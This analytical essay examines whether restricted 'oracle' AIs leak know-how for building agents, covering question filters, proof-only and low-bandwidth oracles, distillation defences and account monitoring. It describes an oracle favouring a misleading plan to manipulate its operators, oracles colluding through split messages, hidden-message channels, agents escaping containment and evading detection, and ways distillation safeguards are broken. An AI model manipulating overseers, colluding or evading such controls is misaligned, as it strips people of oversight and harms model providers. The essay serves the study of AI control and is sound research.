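Such a budget would be very tight. If A_safe is 0.05 and the increases add up, 1,000 answers may add only 0.00005 each on average. When the underlying risk is one in a million, the predictor would have to detect a change of about five in 100 billion. No forecast of what strangers will do with an answer is likely to be that precise. The designers could cautiously assume that every answer adds 0.01, but the oracle would then use up its budget after five answers.

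## Can questions and answers that lead to agents be recognised?

The 2012 isolation plan included rules for what people may ask the oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred asking it for predictions to asking it to solve problems, so an operator would ask what inflation will be next year rather than how to bring it down. They said questions should be narrow, and people should be able to check the answers and reverse any action based on them. The operators would publish the list of questions in advance, and a supermajority would have to approve each one.

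These rules suit an oracle that may have goals of its own, because a narrow question leaves it little room to manipulate people, and people can catch a lie when they can check the answer. The rules protect much less against an outsider who wants to build an agent. The bicycle company's program sends the oracle only narrow requests for predictions. Anyone can check in December whether the company leads the market, and the company can reverse a price cut the following Monday.

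Advance publication would hurt the program most, because each of its questions includes everything that has happened so far, and nobody can write June's questions in January. But a year's notice would also stop a hospital from asking about an epidemic that began last week, and a week's notice would only make the program a week late. The vote mainly limits how many questions people can ask. Nine reviewers who spend a minute on each question could easily handle the program's 20 a week, but the 2 million questions needed to train a student on 100,000 business situations would take each reviewer about 17 working years. To stop the slower program, the reviewers would have to recognise what its questions are for.

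### When the best answer is an agent

A reviewer would allow the question "How can cancer be cured?", but *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* warns that the best answer might include building an agent.

*Tools want to become agents*, by Armstrong, argues that the best plan for almost any goal is to turn the oracle into an agent. The oracle is probably the most capable researcher its controller has, and as an agent it could pursue a goal such as curing a disease without waiting for the next question. The more capable the oracle is, the better this plan becomes. The plan might instead involve copying the oracle's software into a new design, or it might create an agent as a side effect of something complicated.

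Commenters on Armstrong's post objected that most tasks are bounded. They argued that an AI told to make a million paperclips and stop won't turn itself into a paperclip-making agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. They also gave the example of Google Maps, which doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" only ends the AI's calculation, and doesn't limit what the plan does once people carry it out. He thought anyone who could write a goal that limits the plan's effects would already have solved most of the problem of making AI safe.

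The Google Maps example supports both sides of the argument. The program can't answer with an agent because its programmers restricted its search to routes, which aren't agents. Another commenter added that narrowing a search safely is the hard part, since navigation software still sends drivers into water and the wrong way down one-way streets. A cure for cancer could take almost any form, so nobody can narrow that search as tightly without excluding possible cures.

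One commenter expected the oracle at least to say bluntly that the most efficient cure was to remove its restrictions and give it the job. Armstrong answered that people would stop a plan labelled that way. Suppose the plan works 90% of the time if people follow it, and they follow it 10% of the time under an honest description and 95% of the time under a misleading, reassuring one. The honest version then succeeds 9% of the time and the misleading version about 86%, so an oracle that ranks plans by their real chance of success will put the misleading one first. The planning oracle that Arbital describes assumes that people will carry out the plan, so it scores both versions at 90% and does not favour the misleading one, though its best plan may still be to create an agent.

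A predictor doesn't propose plans, so a hospital would have to list research programmes and ask which is most likely to produce a cure by 2040. The best programme might be to give the predictor each day's results and treat every new patient with whichever treatment has the highest forecast. Doctors already run trials that shift patients towards the treatments that are doing better, and this version might save many lives. But it would also be an agent that works the same way as the bicycle program, so a filter that blocked every answer containing an agent would block it. A filter that allowed the trial would have to distinguish harmless agents from dangerous ones, which is much harder than spotting the word "agent" in a plan.

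### Knowledge with more than one use

Many answers that help people build agents don't mention agents. A builder needs fast ways to search through options, records of what has been tried, and methods for recovering when a step fails, but a parcel company needs all of these to plan deliveries. People can also divide a suspicious question into ordinary-looking parts and combine the answers later.

Even very good reviewers would stop far more innocent questions than dangerous ones. Suppose one question in 10,000 comes from someone building a dangerous agent, and the reviewers catch 99% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the rest. Out of a million questions, they would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones but also stop 9,999 innocent ones, about 99% of all the questions they stopped. The owner would soon be under pressure to relax the filter, and the answer to the one dangerous question they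 missed might be enough to build the agent.

Reviewers would probably do better if they also knew who was asking and why. Chemical suppliers check this when a customer orders something toxic. A university hospital that asks about tumours is easier to trust than a company registered last week. But checking who is asking fails when someone trustworthy builds an agent without thinking of it as one, as the hospital in the cancer example might.

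### Documents that an AI would have written

A user could also ask the oracle to predict a document, such as the most important cancer paper of 2030. To do this well, the oracle would have to work out much of the science. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues warn that the predicted author may not be human. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was most likely played by top humans, but one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, the more impressive the requested document, the higher the probability a predictor should assign to an AI having written it. When Hubinger and colleagues had the language model GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, the article ended by stating that an AI had written it.

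If the predicted author is a hostile AI, the oracle will write what that AI would write, including any attempt to manipulate the reader. This can be dangerous even if the oracle is less intelligent than the AI it imitates. Similarly, it would be unwise to listen to a human researcher who tried hard to advise people exactly as a hostile superintelligence would.

The danger depends on comparing two probabilities. Let m be the probability that a hostile superintelligence already exists and would produce the requested document, and let h be the probability that people would produce it without one. Given that the document exists, the probability that the AI was behind it is

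m / (m + h)

If m is 1 in 1,000 and h is 1 in 10, this probability is about 1%. If the user asks for something people are very unlikely to write, such as a complete solution to AI safety within a year, h might be 1 in a million, which would raise the probability to 99.9%. The oracle therefore becomes less trustworthy as users ask for answers that people are less likely to write.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies and find a weakness in each.

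| Remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Ask about a world where a war or the loss of chip factories has held AI back | A hostile AI might already exist, so m never falls to zero |
| Train only on older data and predict only the past | The model loses recent knowledge |
| Ask about a world where developers use safer methods | Someone has to know which methods are safer |
| Ask the model which questions are safe | An AI might be the predicted author of that answer too |
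| Divide the work into many short predictions | Each prediction may be another chance to imitate a hostile AI |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some will get through, and an AI could persuade people to write for it |
| Ask only for what people could have written | The oracle's superhuman abilities go unused |

The last and most practical remedy is for users to make a series of increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, since asking for more would raise the risk without any gain. Hubinger and colleagues expect these methods to work only up to roughly the level of the best human groups.

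The problem should be smaller for a predictor that works as Bengio and colleagues intend. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a user can only specify what the model observes, such as a paper that says a drug works. Bengio and colleagues' design separates claims from facts, so a user can ask about the drug itself and the predictor doesn't have to imagine an author. The separation should also partly protect against hidden commands. If a stored web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the predictor treats them as something a person wrote rather than as an order.

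The separation also makes one kind of risky question easy to recognise. Statements about what someone writes or says have a distinct form, so a simple program could refuse every question about what an unidentified or future author would write. Without this filter, an agent-builder could ask at each step what the best business AI of 2030 would do next, and so run a rough imitation of an agent that nobody has built. The filter would remove most of the oracle's ability to draft text, but the oracle could still answer factual questions, including forecasts of what each action will lead to. The bicycle program needs only those forecasts.

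### An oracle that returns only proofs

Since questions reveal little about their purpose, an owner might restrict the form of the answers instead. The strictest proposal is to accept only mathematical proofs. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and that checking a proof takes little computation. The AI could even be hostile, because the checker would reject any false proof. In a version described in the LessWrong post *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, people write a theorem and the AI looks for a proof. The checker then releases a single bit, 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, and discards the proof.

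A proof-only oracle would be extremely useful to mathematicians and programmers. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic recently produced a machine-checkable version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task mathematicians had expected to take years. *Provably Safe AI*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, reports that AI can write programs with proofs of their correctness in 82% of attempts in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. However, Anthropic's model produced its proof by running several dozen agents, so a proof-only oracle may in practice be an agent whose output passes through a proof checker.

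It is of little use outside mathematics and software, because nobody can write "this drug cures cancer" as a theorem. Even when a claim can be stated formally, the statement has to mean what its author intended. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, treats this as a separate difficulty from finding the proof. A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification was sensible.

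Limiting the AI to one-bit answers doesn't stop users from extracting a design, either. The LessWrong post explains that a user can ask whether any suitable design begins with 0, then ask about the next bit, and continue until they have the whole design. Some answers require proof that no suitable design begins with the given bits. An ordinary one-way proof may not be able to establish this efficiently, so in the post's scheme the AI and the checker exchange a series of messages. If the user asks for the first suitable design in alphabetical order, only one answer is correct, so the AI can't hide a message in its choice. But it can still steer people towards other questions by refusing to prove some things, which the post calls a potentially fatal problem.

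Unfortunately, the design can be an agent. Suppose the bicycle company has a good business simulator. "There is a program of under a million bits that leads the market in at least 900 of these 1,000 simulated years" is a precise mathematical statement, because running the program settles whether it is true. About a million yes-or-no questions would then produce an agent selected entirely for its results. A proof-only oracle can't run a real company week by week, because no theorem can establish what real customers will do. But for a builder with an accurate simulator, it might be a better source of agents than a predictor. The owner could make the oracle safe by accepting only theorems from pure mathematics, but it would then be useful mainly to mathematicians.

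### A fixed list of forecasts

Another narrow oracle would take no questions. Every morning it would publish forecasts of the same 200 quantities, such as river levels, hospital admissions and the wheat harvest. Farmers and hospitals would benefit a great deal, but a central bank would benefit less because it couldn't ask what a rate rise would do. The inflation forecast would already take into account whatever the oracle expected the bank to decide.

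Without forecasts for each possible action, the bicycle program has nothing to compare. A company could try announcing a plan, checking whether the next day's forecast of national bicycle sales went up, and cancelling the plan if it didn't. This would work only for companies large enough to affect national sales. It would also be slow, at one plan a day, and a good forecaster would learn to expect the cancellations and react less to the announcements. A student trained on the list would get 73,000 numbers a year about the same 200 quantities, which would help it forecast those quantities but not much else.

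So the list would be a poor starting point for a new agent, but it could make existing agents more effective. A trading program that already buys wheat would make more money with a better forecast of the harvest. The owner has to choose the list with this in mind, and should also be wary of quantities that a forecast can change. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a predicted fall in the stock market that causes a sell-off and so comes true. It mentions a partial remedy, in which people commit to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator gives a certain result, and the model forecasts what would happen in that case. It is simpler to leave share prices off the list and forecast quantities such as river levels instead.

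### An oracle that only allows or blocks

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe could also be sold on its own, as an oracle that only approves or rejects actions proposed by another system. Many companies would want it, because it would let them use capable agents with less risk. Its users would already have an agent, so the danger is that the oracle would make that agent better at pursuing its goals.

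Whether they can be recognised depends mainly on who defines the harm. Suppose a customer can define it as "the company misses its sales target" and can also choose the default action that the oracle compares each proposal with. The customer starts with one of the twenty actions as the default and asks whether another would make missing the target more likely. If the oracle allows the new action, the customer makes that action the default for the next comparison. After 19 comparisons, the customer has an action about as good as the best of the twenty, and has used a safety device to rebuild the bicycle program.

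The owner can prevent this by keeping both the harm and the default fixed. Bengio and colleagues suggest harms such as making it harder for people to inspect or shut down the system, or concentrating economic, computational or political resources in one actor beyond a set limit. With a fixed list, a customer can learn from the verdicts which actions are dangerous but not which are profitable. An agent could still use the verdicts to learn which harmful actions the oracle fails to catch.

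The default also has to be safe. Withholding an answer is usually harmless, but Bengio and colleagues note that an agent needs a cautious default action for when the guardrail blocks its first choice. For a self-driving lorry on a motorway, stopping could kill someone. Each kind of agent would need its own default, and the owner would have to approve them all, because a customer who chose the defaults would again control half of the comparison.

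## Can limiting or altering the answers prevent training on them?

The bicycle company needed 2 million answers to train its student model. An owner who can't tell what the questions are for might therefore sell fewer answers, or shorter ones. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs for limited oracles. The paper assumes that the oracle is superintelligent, wants to escape, and knows at least one message that would get people to release it. It then looks for ways to get honest answers from the oracle anyway.

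### Rewarding only unread answers

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose someone asks how many bicycles the country will buy in December. Usually the oracle shuts down without a reward, and people then read the forecast. But occasionally, say one time in 100, an "erasure" happens. A program hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the December figure, and scores the forecast against it. If o is the forecast, F the true figure and E the erasure, the expected reward is

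P(E) × the average of −(F − o)², given E

The oracle's expected reward is highest when o is the average value of F in a world where nobody reads the forecast. A message that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward when anyone reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. For the company in the example, a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, which is the kind of answer Bengio and colleagues want from their predictor. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant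 in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so the owner doesn't have to discard real answers.

Anyone can still use the answers that people read. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that their design doesn't limit how much the oracle can output, since one erasure can cover many questions. The error in published forecasts would hardly affect the bicycle program either, because its forecasts influence sales mainly through the action it takes, and each question already specifies that action.

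The design does restrict a builder in one way, because the scoring program has to be able to check a forecast against reality after an erasure. Nobody could get reliable answers about 100,000 invented bicycle companies. But for the same reason, a hospital couldn't ask whether a treatment works unless it was prepared to test the treatment whenever an erasure happened.

### Answers from a short list

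The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list that its designers believe is safe. For example, the list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle would name the one whose shares it predicts will do best. If the designers think no message under a certain length could persuade anyone to release the oracle, they could allow every shorter message.

Safe answers can become dangerous when combined. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, a question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs 10 bits, but the designers trust only messages of up to 5 bits. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer, but they might also each supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second. This stops the oracles from colluding, but it doesn't stop an outsider from combining honest answers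 to build an agent.

A short list also works well for the bicycle company. It can number its twenty possible actions and ask the oracle each Monday which one is most likely to make the company the market leader. The oracle then compares the actions as well as forecasting their results, and the program only has to carry out the chosen one.

### How much can the answers contain?

If each answer is one of k options, n answers can form k × k × … × k = kⁿ different sequences. Identifying one of these sequences takes

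log₂(kⁿ) = n × log₂ k bits

This is the most information anyone can get from n answers, so it also limits what a student can learn from them. If a builder has already chosen a starting model and a training procedure, the sequence of answers determines the student, so there are at most kⁿ possible students.

An oracle that gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day for a year releases at most 365,000 bits, or about 46 kilobytes. If it can also refuse to answer, each answer has three options and the limit rises by 58%. A single 500-token email can hold up to 8,000 bits if the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so the year's yes-or-no answers would fill about 46 emails. Real text holds less than this maximum because much of it is predictable, but a free-text answer can still hold far more information than a yes or no.

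| What a builder might want | Maximum size | Time needed at 1,000 bits a day |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of a model with 32 billion of them, at 2 bytes each | 64 gigabytes | 1.4 million years |
| 800,000 worked solutions, as DeepSeek used for its students | 8 gigabytes | 175,000 years |
| 78 recordings of an agent at work, as Xiao and colleagues used | 6.6 megabytes | 145 years |
| A program of a million bits | 125 kilobytes | 2.7 years |
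| 66,000 comparisons, as DeepSeek used for a reward model | 8 kilobytes | 66 days |
| 50 weekly choices among twenty actions | 27 bytes | 5 hours |

So the cap would make it practically impossible to train a student on long texts. It would only slow down a builder who wants a reward model, and it would hardly affect the bicycle program.

The cap also has to cover all customers together. If each of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found in February had its own allowance of 46 kilobytes a year, they could collect about 1.1 gigabytes between them. But one large hospital could easily use up a worldwide total of 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day.

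### What does the builder still need?

The sizes in the table can make the cap look safer than it is, because a builder can start from a capable open model. The cap's safety depends on the length of the shortest instructions that would turn that model into the agent the builder wants.

For some skills this is remarkably short. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took an open model with about 7 billion weights, Qwen2.5, and froze all of them. They then changed each layer's weight matrix W to

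W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from the main components of W itself, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share. With 13 of these numbers, or 26 bytes in total, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on a test of school arithmetic from 76% to 91%. With 120 numbers it reached 95%.

The method also worked on harder mathematics. Training just 13 numbers raised the model's average score across six tests, including competition problems, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

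These tests don't show that an oracle could teach every skill in 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have known how to solve the problems, and mainly learned to write longer answers. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in their original training. Llama models, from another developer, barely improved when the team trained fewer than five numbers. All the tests were in mathematics, and nobody knows whether the result holds for running a company. An oracle's knowledge of how thousands of drugs interact wouldn't fit in 26 bytes, so a cap protects that kind of knowledge much better.

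Finding the 26 bytes also took a lot of computation. In the arithmetic experiment, the model went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time, or 90,000 attempts in all. The team repeated the training at several learning rates and kept the best. When the team instead trained 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions, accuracy rose only to 83%. Morris and colleagues think this is because a model trained by imitation has to absorb every detail of an example, relevant or not, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns only from whether each attempt succeeded.

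This explanation suggests a way round a strict cap. A right-or-wrong verdict is one bit, so the verdicts on all 90,000 attempts total at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. The arithmetic problems had known answers, so the team could check the attempts itself. A builder who wanted to train a student to judge business plans would have no answer key, but could ask the oracle whether each plan was likely to succeed. At 1,000 verdicts a day, a training run of the same size would take 90 days. Training on business plans might need many more attempts, but each would still need only a one-bit verdict.

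Morris and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit. If that trend continues, the instructions that a builder lacks will get shorter as open models improve, so a cap that is strict enough today might be too loose in a few years.

### A short answer can replace a long search

Counting bits also doesn't measure how hard they are to obtain without an oracle. Suppose a builder has a list of 1,024 ways to train an agent, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order would take about 43 years on average. An oracle that can predict which one works can identify it in 10 bits. In general, b bits can replace about 2^(b−1) tests, so each additional bit roughly doubles the time saved.

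Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend a very similar use of the low-bandwidth oracle. Users would give it a list of research projects, possibly including some in machine learning, and ask which is most likely to succeed. They would then fund that project and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This could be extremely valuable for medical research, but also equally valuable for building a more capable agent.

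A searcher often doesn't need an oracle if tests are cheap. Anyone with a modest budget can find the 13 numbers by reinforcement learning. The oracle's short answers help most where tests are slow or expensive, as in drug development, large-scale AI training and business strategy. Honest users would also benefit most in these areas.

### Withholding the reasoning

Companies that sell access to language models can't impose such a strict cap because their customers want text, so they have tried to make the text less useful for training. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full version is especially useful for training another model.

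Summaries seem to protect the reasoning less than the companies hoped. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the summaries and final answers of smaller commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Immediately after this training, a summary could look like a good defence. But after some reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, in the cases where the team could compare the two, these students did about as well as students trained on the full reasoning.

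The order of training explains much of this. Javaheri and colleagues found that imitation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone. Imitation makes a student more likely to find a correct solution occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it do so reliably, so the imitated text doesn't need to be very good. The experiments used small students and only mathematics, so they don't show how well summaries would protect a much larger model's skill at, say, running a business. But the bicycle company's builder planned to use reinforcement learning anyway, so a defence that works only before that stage would help little.

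Withholding reasoning also harms honest users. A doctor who receives a diagnosis without the full reasoning is less likely to notice a mistake. A predictor has even less to withhold, because a bare probability contains no reasoning and customers pay for the probability itself. Someone building an agent can use these probabilities as rewards or to run a simulation without needing the reasoning.

### Altering the text

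Another approach is to alter the text so that it harms any student trained on it. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, developed a well-known version. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token. Their method makes it favour the ones that would do most damage to a student, by drawing each token with a probability proportional to

exp( log p(token) / τ + λ × D(token) )

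Here p(token) is the probability the teacher would normally assign to the token, and τ controls how random the choice is. D(token) estimates how much training on that token would worsen a student's performance on a chosen task, and λ sets how much weight D(token) gets.

The owner doesn't know which student an outsider will train, so the method estimates D with a small stand-in model that the owner has. It finds the small change to the stand-in's weights that would worsen its performance fastest. For every token the teacher generates, it runs the stand-in twice, once with the change and once without, and gives a high D to tokens that the change makes more probable.

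The teacher could still answer 70% of arithmetic problems correctly while a student trained on its text did worse than before training. Making the teacher's choices more random would have the same effect only if its accuracy fell to 20%. The student and the stand-in came from different model families, so the method doesn't depend on guessing the student exactly.

But the text also became much less pleasant to read. At about 71% accuracy, one answer to a question about a painter's sales began with stray words such as "fiber" and "drinks" and a claim that the model wasn't designed to help with sales calculations. A correct solution followed. Customers would probably not accept such answers from an oracle they consult about medicine.

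The protection proved fragile in later tests. Libon and colleagues note that, in the original set-up, a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy lowers the student's by about 40%. But when they cleaned up the collected text in a simple way before training, the student's accuracy recovered significantly. They argue that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies how many questions the attacker can ask, how many different prompts they have, and what the service lets them see and control.

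Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of the method, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student did almost as well after reinforcement learning as one trained on unaltered text. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, which they attribute to the teacher being very bad. They think a company probably wouldn't accept even a 10% loss.

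A predictor has much less room for this kind of alteration. A language model can word a correct answer in many ways, and its owner can choose among them without making the answer wrong. But if the correct forecast is 0.70, the predictor has to report 0.70 to be accurate. Any change large enough to mislead a student model would also mislead customers and undermine the honesty that makes the predictor safe.

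Adding random errors to the answers would hurt a customer who asks one important question more than someone who asks many to train a model. Suppose the owner adds an independent random error to every forecast, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A manager who asks a single question gets the whole error. A model trained on the answers to 100 similar questions learns something close to their average, whose error has a standard deviation of only 10/√100, or 1 point.

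### Marking the text

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the owner of a model hides in its output. The owner can later look for the pattern in another model's output to check whether that model was trained on the watermarked output. The watermark doesn't make the training less effective.

A simple watermark might use a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary at each step, and make the model choose marked tokens slightly more often than usual. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 500 would be marked, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the owner finds 600, that is more than six standard deviations above average and very unlikely to be chance. Readers would hardly notice the watermark, so it degrades the answers for honest users much less than altering the text to harm models trained on it.

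A student that trains on marked text may pick up part of the pattern. If it picks up a tenth of the preference, 510 of every 1,000 tokens it writes would be marked instead of 600. The owner would then need 100 times as much text, about 100,000 tokens, to be equally sure. The owner could easily collect that much from a public chatbot, but would find it much harder with an agent that runs one company's business and publishes nothing. Javaheri and colleagues also warn that methods based on subtle patterns in text tend to be brittle.

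The owner of a predictor would have to hide the watermark in digits too small to matter, such as the difference between 0.9712 and 0.9713. A student model would probably not learn to reproduce these digits, and if it is trained only on the oracle's verdicts, its training data doesn't include the numbers. Even a successful watermark would only let the owner detect that an agent was built from the oracle's answers, perhaps after the agent had already caused harm. It could still deter companies that fear being sued.

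### Watching the accounts

Monitoring customers has the clearest record of success so far, and most of the evidence comes from campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026. In February, Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges it had detected to the Chinese company MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions often looked harmless individually, but very similar ones arrived in huge numbers and focused on a few valuable skills, such as programming and using tools, which revealed the campaigns. Some of DeepSeek's questions made Claude grade answers, so that it served as a reward model.

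Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its questions to the new version within 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers distillation alongside crimes such as fraud and hacking. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company was now accusing seven laboratories of distilling Claude, and one campaign by Alibaba had involved 151 million exchanges.

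In the same month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint warning about distillation. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024, and called this the core of the companies' development strategy. These accusations come from rival companies and a rival government. Javaheri and colleagues list Google among the companies that reported distillation attacks in 2026, but they also note that others had rebutted earlier allegations against DeepSeek. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further.

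At the end of September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the earliest activity it found dated from the first week of July. In this case, too, the operators obtained the material through the ordinary channel for answers, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

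The most encouraging figures came in October from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the reduction to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. These safeguards seem to disrupt honest users fairly little. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, although customers may have to pay for requests that the system blocks.

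Even a 99% reduction may not be enough. Cutting the 151 million exchanges by 99% would leave about 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. The remaining exchanges might be less useful, particularly if they contain less reasoning. Also, Anthropic can measure only the campaigns it knows about.

The owner of a sequestered oracle would have some advantages over Anthropic. It could accept only a few hundred customers, and would notice immediately if one of them asked 2 million questions. But it would probably not notice a builder who asks for 10 bits of information about how to train an agent. An honest customer may also collect many answers over the years and later decide to train a model on them. Closing the account at that point wouldn't remove the answers the customer already has.

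### The same information serves both

Javaheri and colleagues illustrate the basic problem with a mathematical proof. A researcher asks a model for the proof because the steps are useful, and someone else asks for the same proof to improve a rival model with them. Leaving out steps would make the answer worse for both. Javaheri and colleagues are more optimistic about examining many related questions together, and about refusing whole subjects where the danger is high. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions, which reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to copy its skills in that area.

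Refusing to answer questions on a subject prevents people from training on the answers, but it also blocks honest uses. That may be acceptable for cybersecurity, which is a small part of what people ask a chatbot about. However, an owner who wanted to stop people from training business agents would have to refuse questions about prices, competitors and sales, and would lose most of the oracle's commercial customers.

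A user usually wants to know about one case, whereas a student model needs to learn something that applies to many. The answer to "Will this bridge stand for another twenty years?" is very useful to the town that owns the bridge but teaches a student model little about other cases. The answer to "Which design makes bridges last longest?" is useful to every engineer and every student model. An owner could therefore make distillation harder by mainly answering questions about particular cases and limiting how many each customer can ask. This would rule out many of the oracle's scientific uses, because science consists largely of answers that apply to many cases. The bicycle program would still work, since it asks only about one company's next move.

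## If others will build agents anyway, does the leak matter?

By late 2026 the bicycle company can buy an agent from one of several AI companies instead of building its own. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together on cyberattacks nobody had asked for. With such agents already in use, a few more built from an oracle's answers might make little difference.

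### Two complaints about oracles

Critics of oracles often conflate the claim that nobody can build a safe oracle with the claim that a safe oracle wouldn't stop other people from building agents. Defenders complain that critics assert the first and, when pressed, fall back on the claim that somebody will build agents, which is much easier to defend.

The two claims lead to different decisions. If safe oracles are impossible, people should stop trying to build them. If they are possible and others will build agents anyway, a safe oracle could be one of the best defences, because its owner could ask it how to reduce the danger from those agents. If agents are more capable than oracles, companies that build agents may get far ahead before anyone finishes a safe oracle. That is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't make the oracle less safe.

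Steve Byrnes, in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, assumes that someone can build a safe oracle, and argues only against the view that oracles are pointless because agents will outcompete them. His best argument is that every safe design faces similar competition. An agent restricted from having large effects will achieve less than an unrestricted one, so somebody will always be tempted to remove the restriction. People will therefore have to agree to stop somewhere, and Byrnes thinks oracles are a good place, since they already offer much of what people want from AI. An oracle could also give advice on how to design a safe agent. In a 2022 note, Byrnes says the post has some errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

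Byrnes also suggests a simple rule that a general AI may only "output pixels onto a screen". An inspector could check this more easily than they could check whether an agent's effects are small enough. A rogue employee would also find it harder to turn an oracle into an unrestricted agent than to delete an existing agent's restrictions, though he admits the barrier is probably not very high.

In the bicycle program, the oracle obeys the pixel rule all year, but a customer needs only a script to read the pixels and act on them. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover customers' programs too, and inspectors would have to visit thousands of companies instead of a few laboratories. A commenter on the post expected companies to resist any such limit by insisting that their latest upgrade was still a narrow program.

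### The risk with the oracle and without it

The leak matters to the extent that people use the oracle to do harm that would not have happened otherwise. This can be written as

added risk = P(harmful agent, with the oracle) − P(harmful agent, without it)

where a harmful agent is one that causes some specified disaster, such as shutting down a country's power grid, within a specified time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses the same comparison for models whose weights anyone can download. A model that only repeats what people can already get cheaply adds very little risk. According to the framework, most evaluations still fail to make this comparison systematically.

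Let b be the chance that agents built without the oracle cause the disaster in the next ten years, and c the chance that an agent built from the oracle's answers does. If the two are independent, the chance of a disaster with the oracle is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − c), and so

added risk = c × (1 − b)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose b is 10%, and the oracle is no more capable than the agents on sale. Almost anyone who wants a harmful agent will buy an agent and remove its restrictions instead of building one from the oracle's answers, so c might be 0.1%. The oracle then raises the total risk from 10% to 10.09%.

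Now suppose the oracle is far ahead and can forecast how the grid's engineers will respond to each step of an attack, which no agent on sale can do well. If c is 5%, the total risk rises to 14.5%, so the oracle adds 4.5 percentage points, 50 times as much as the weaker oracle.

The leak therefore matters mainly for abilities that existing agents lack. If an oracle writes software about as well as a commercial agent, its owner needn't worry much about what people learn about software from its answers. If it also forecasts the results of political campaigns much better than anything else, the owner should worry about letting it answer questions on politics.

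The formula also shows that the leak can add risk even if others will build agents anyway. The leak adds nothing if b is 100%, because the disaster is then certain to happen without the oracle. But we can be much more confident that other people will build agents than that those agents will shut down the grid.

The result also depends on the period the comparison covers. Suppose the oracle's answers allow someone to build a dangerous agent in 2028 that others would have built in 2031. A comparison that runs until 2040 would show almost no added risk, even though defenders would lose three years of preparation. The framework also cautions that a comparison made on the day of release can't establish how much harm will follow, because people can modify the model later. Likewise, an archive of the oracle's answers may become very useful with the open models of 2029 even if it is of little use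 with today's.

### Will agents leave oracles behind?

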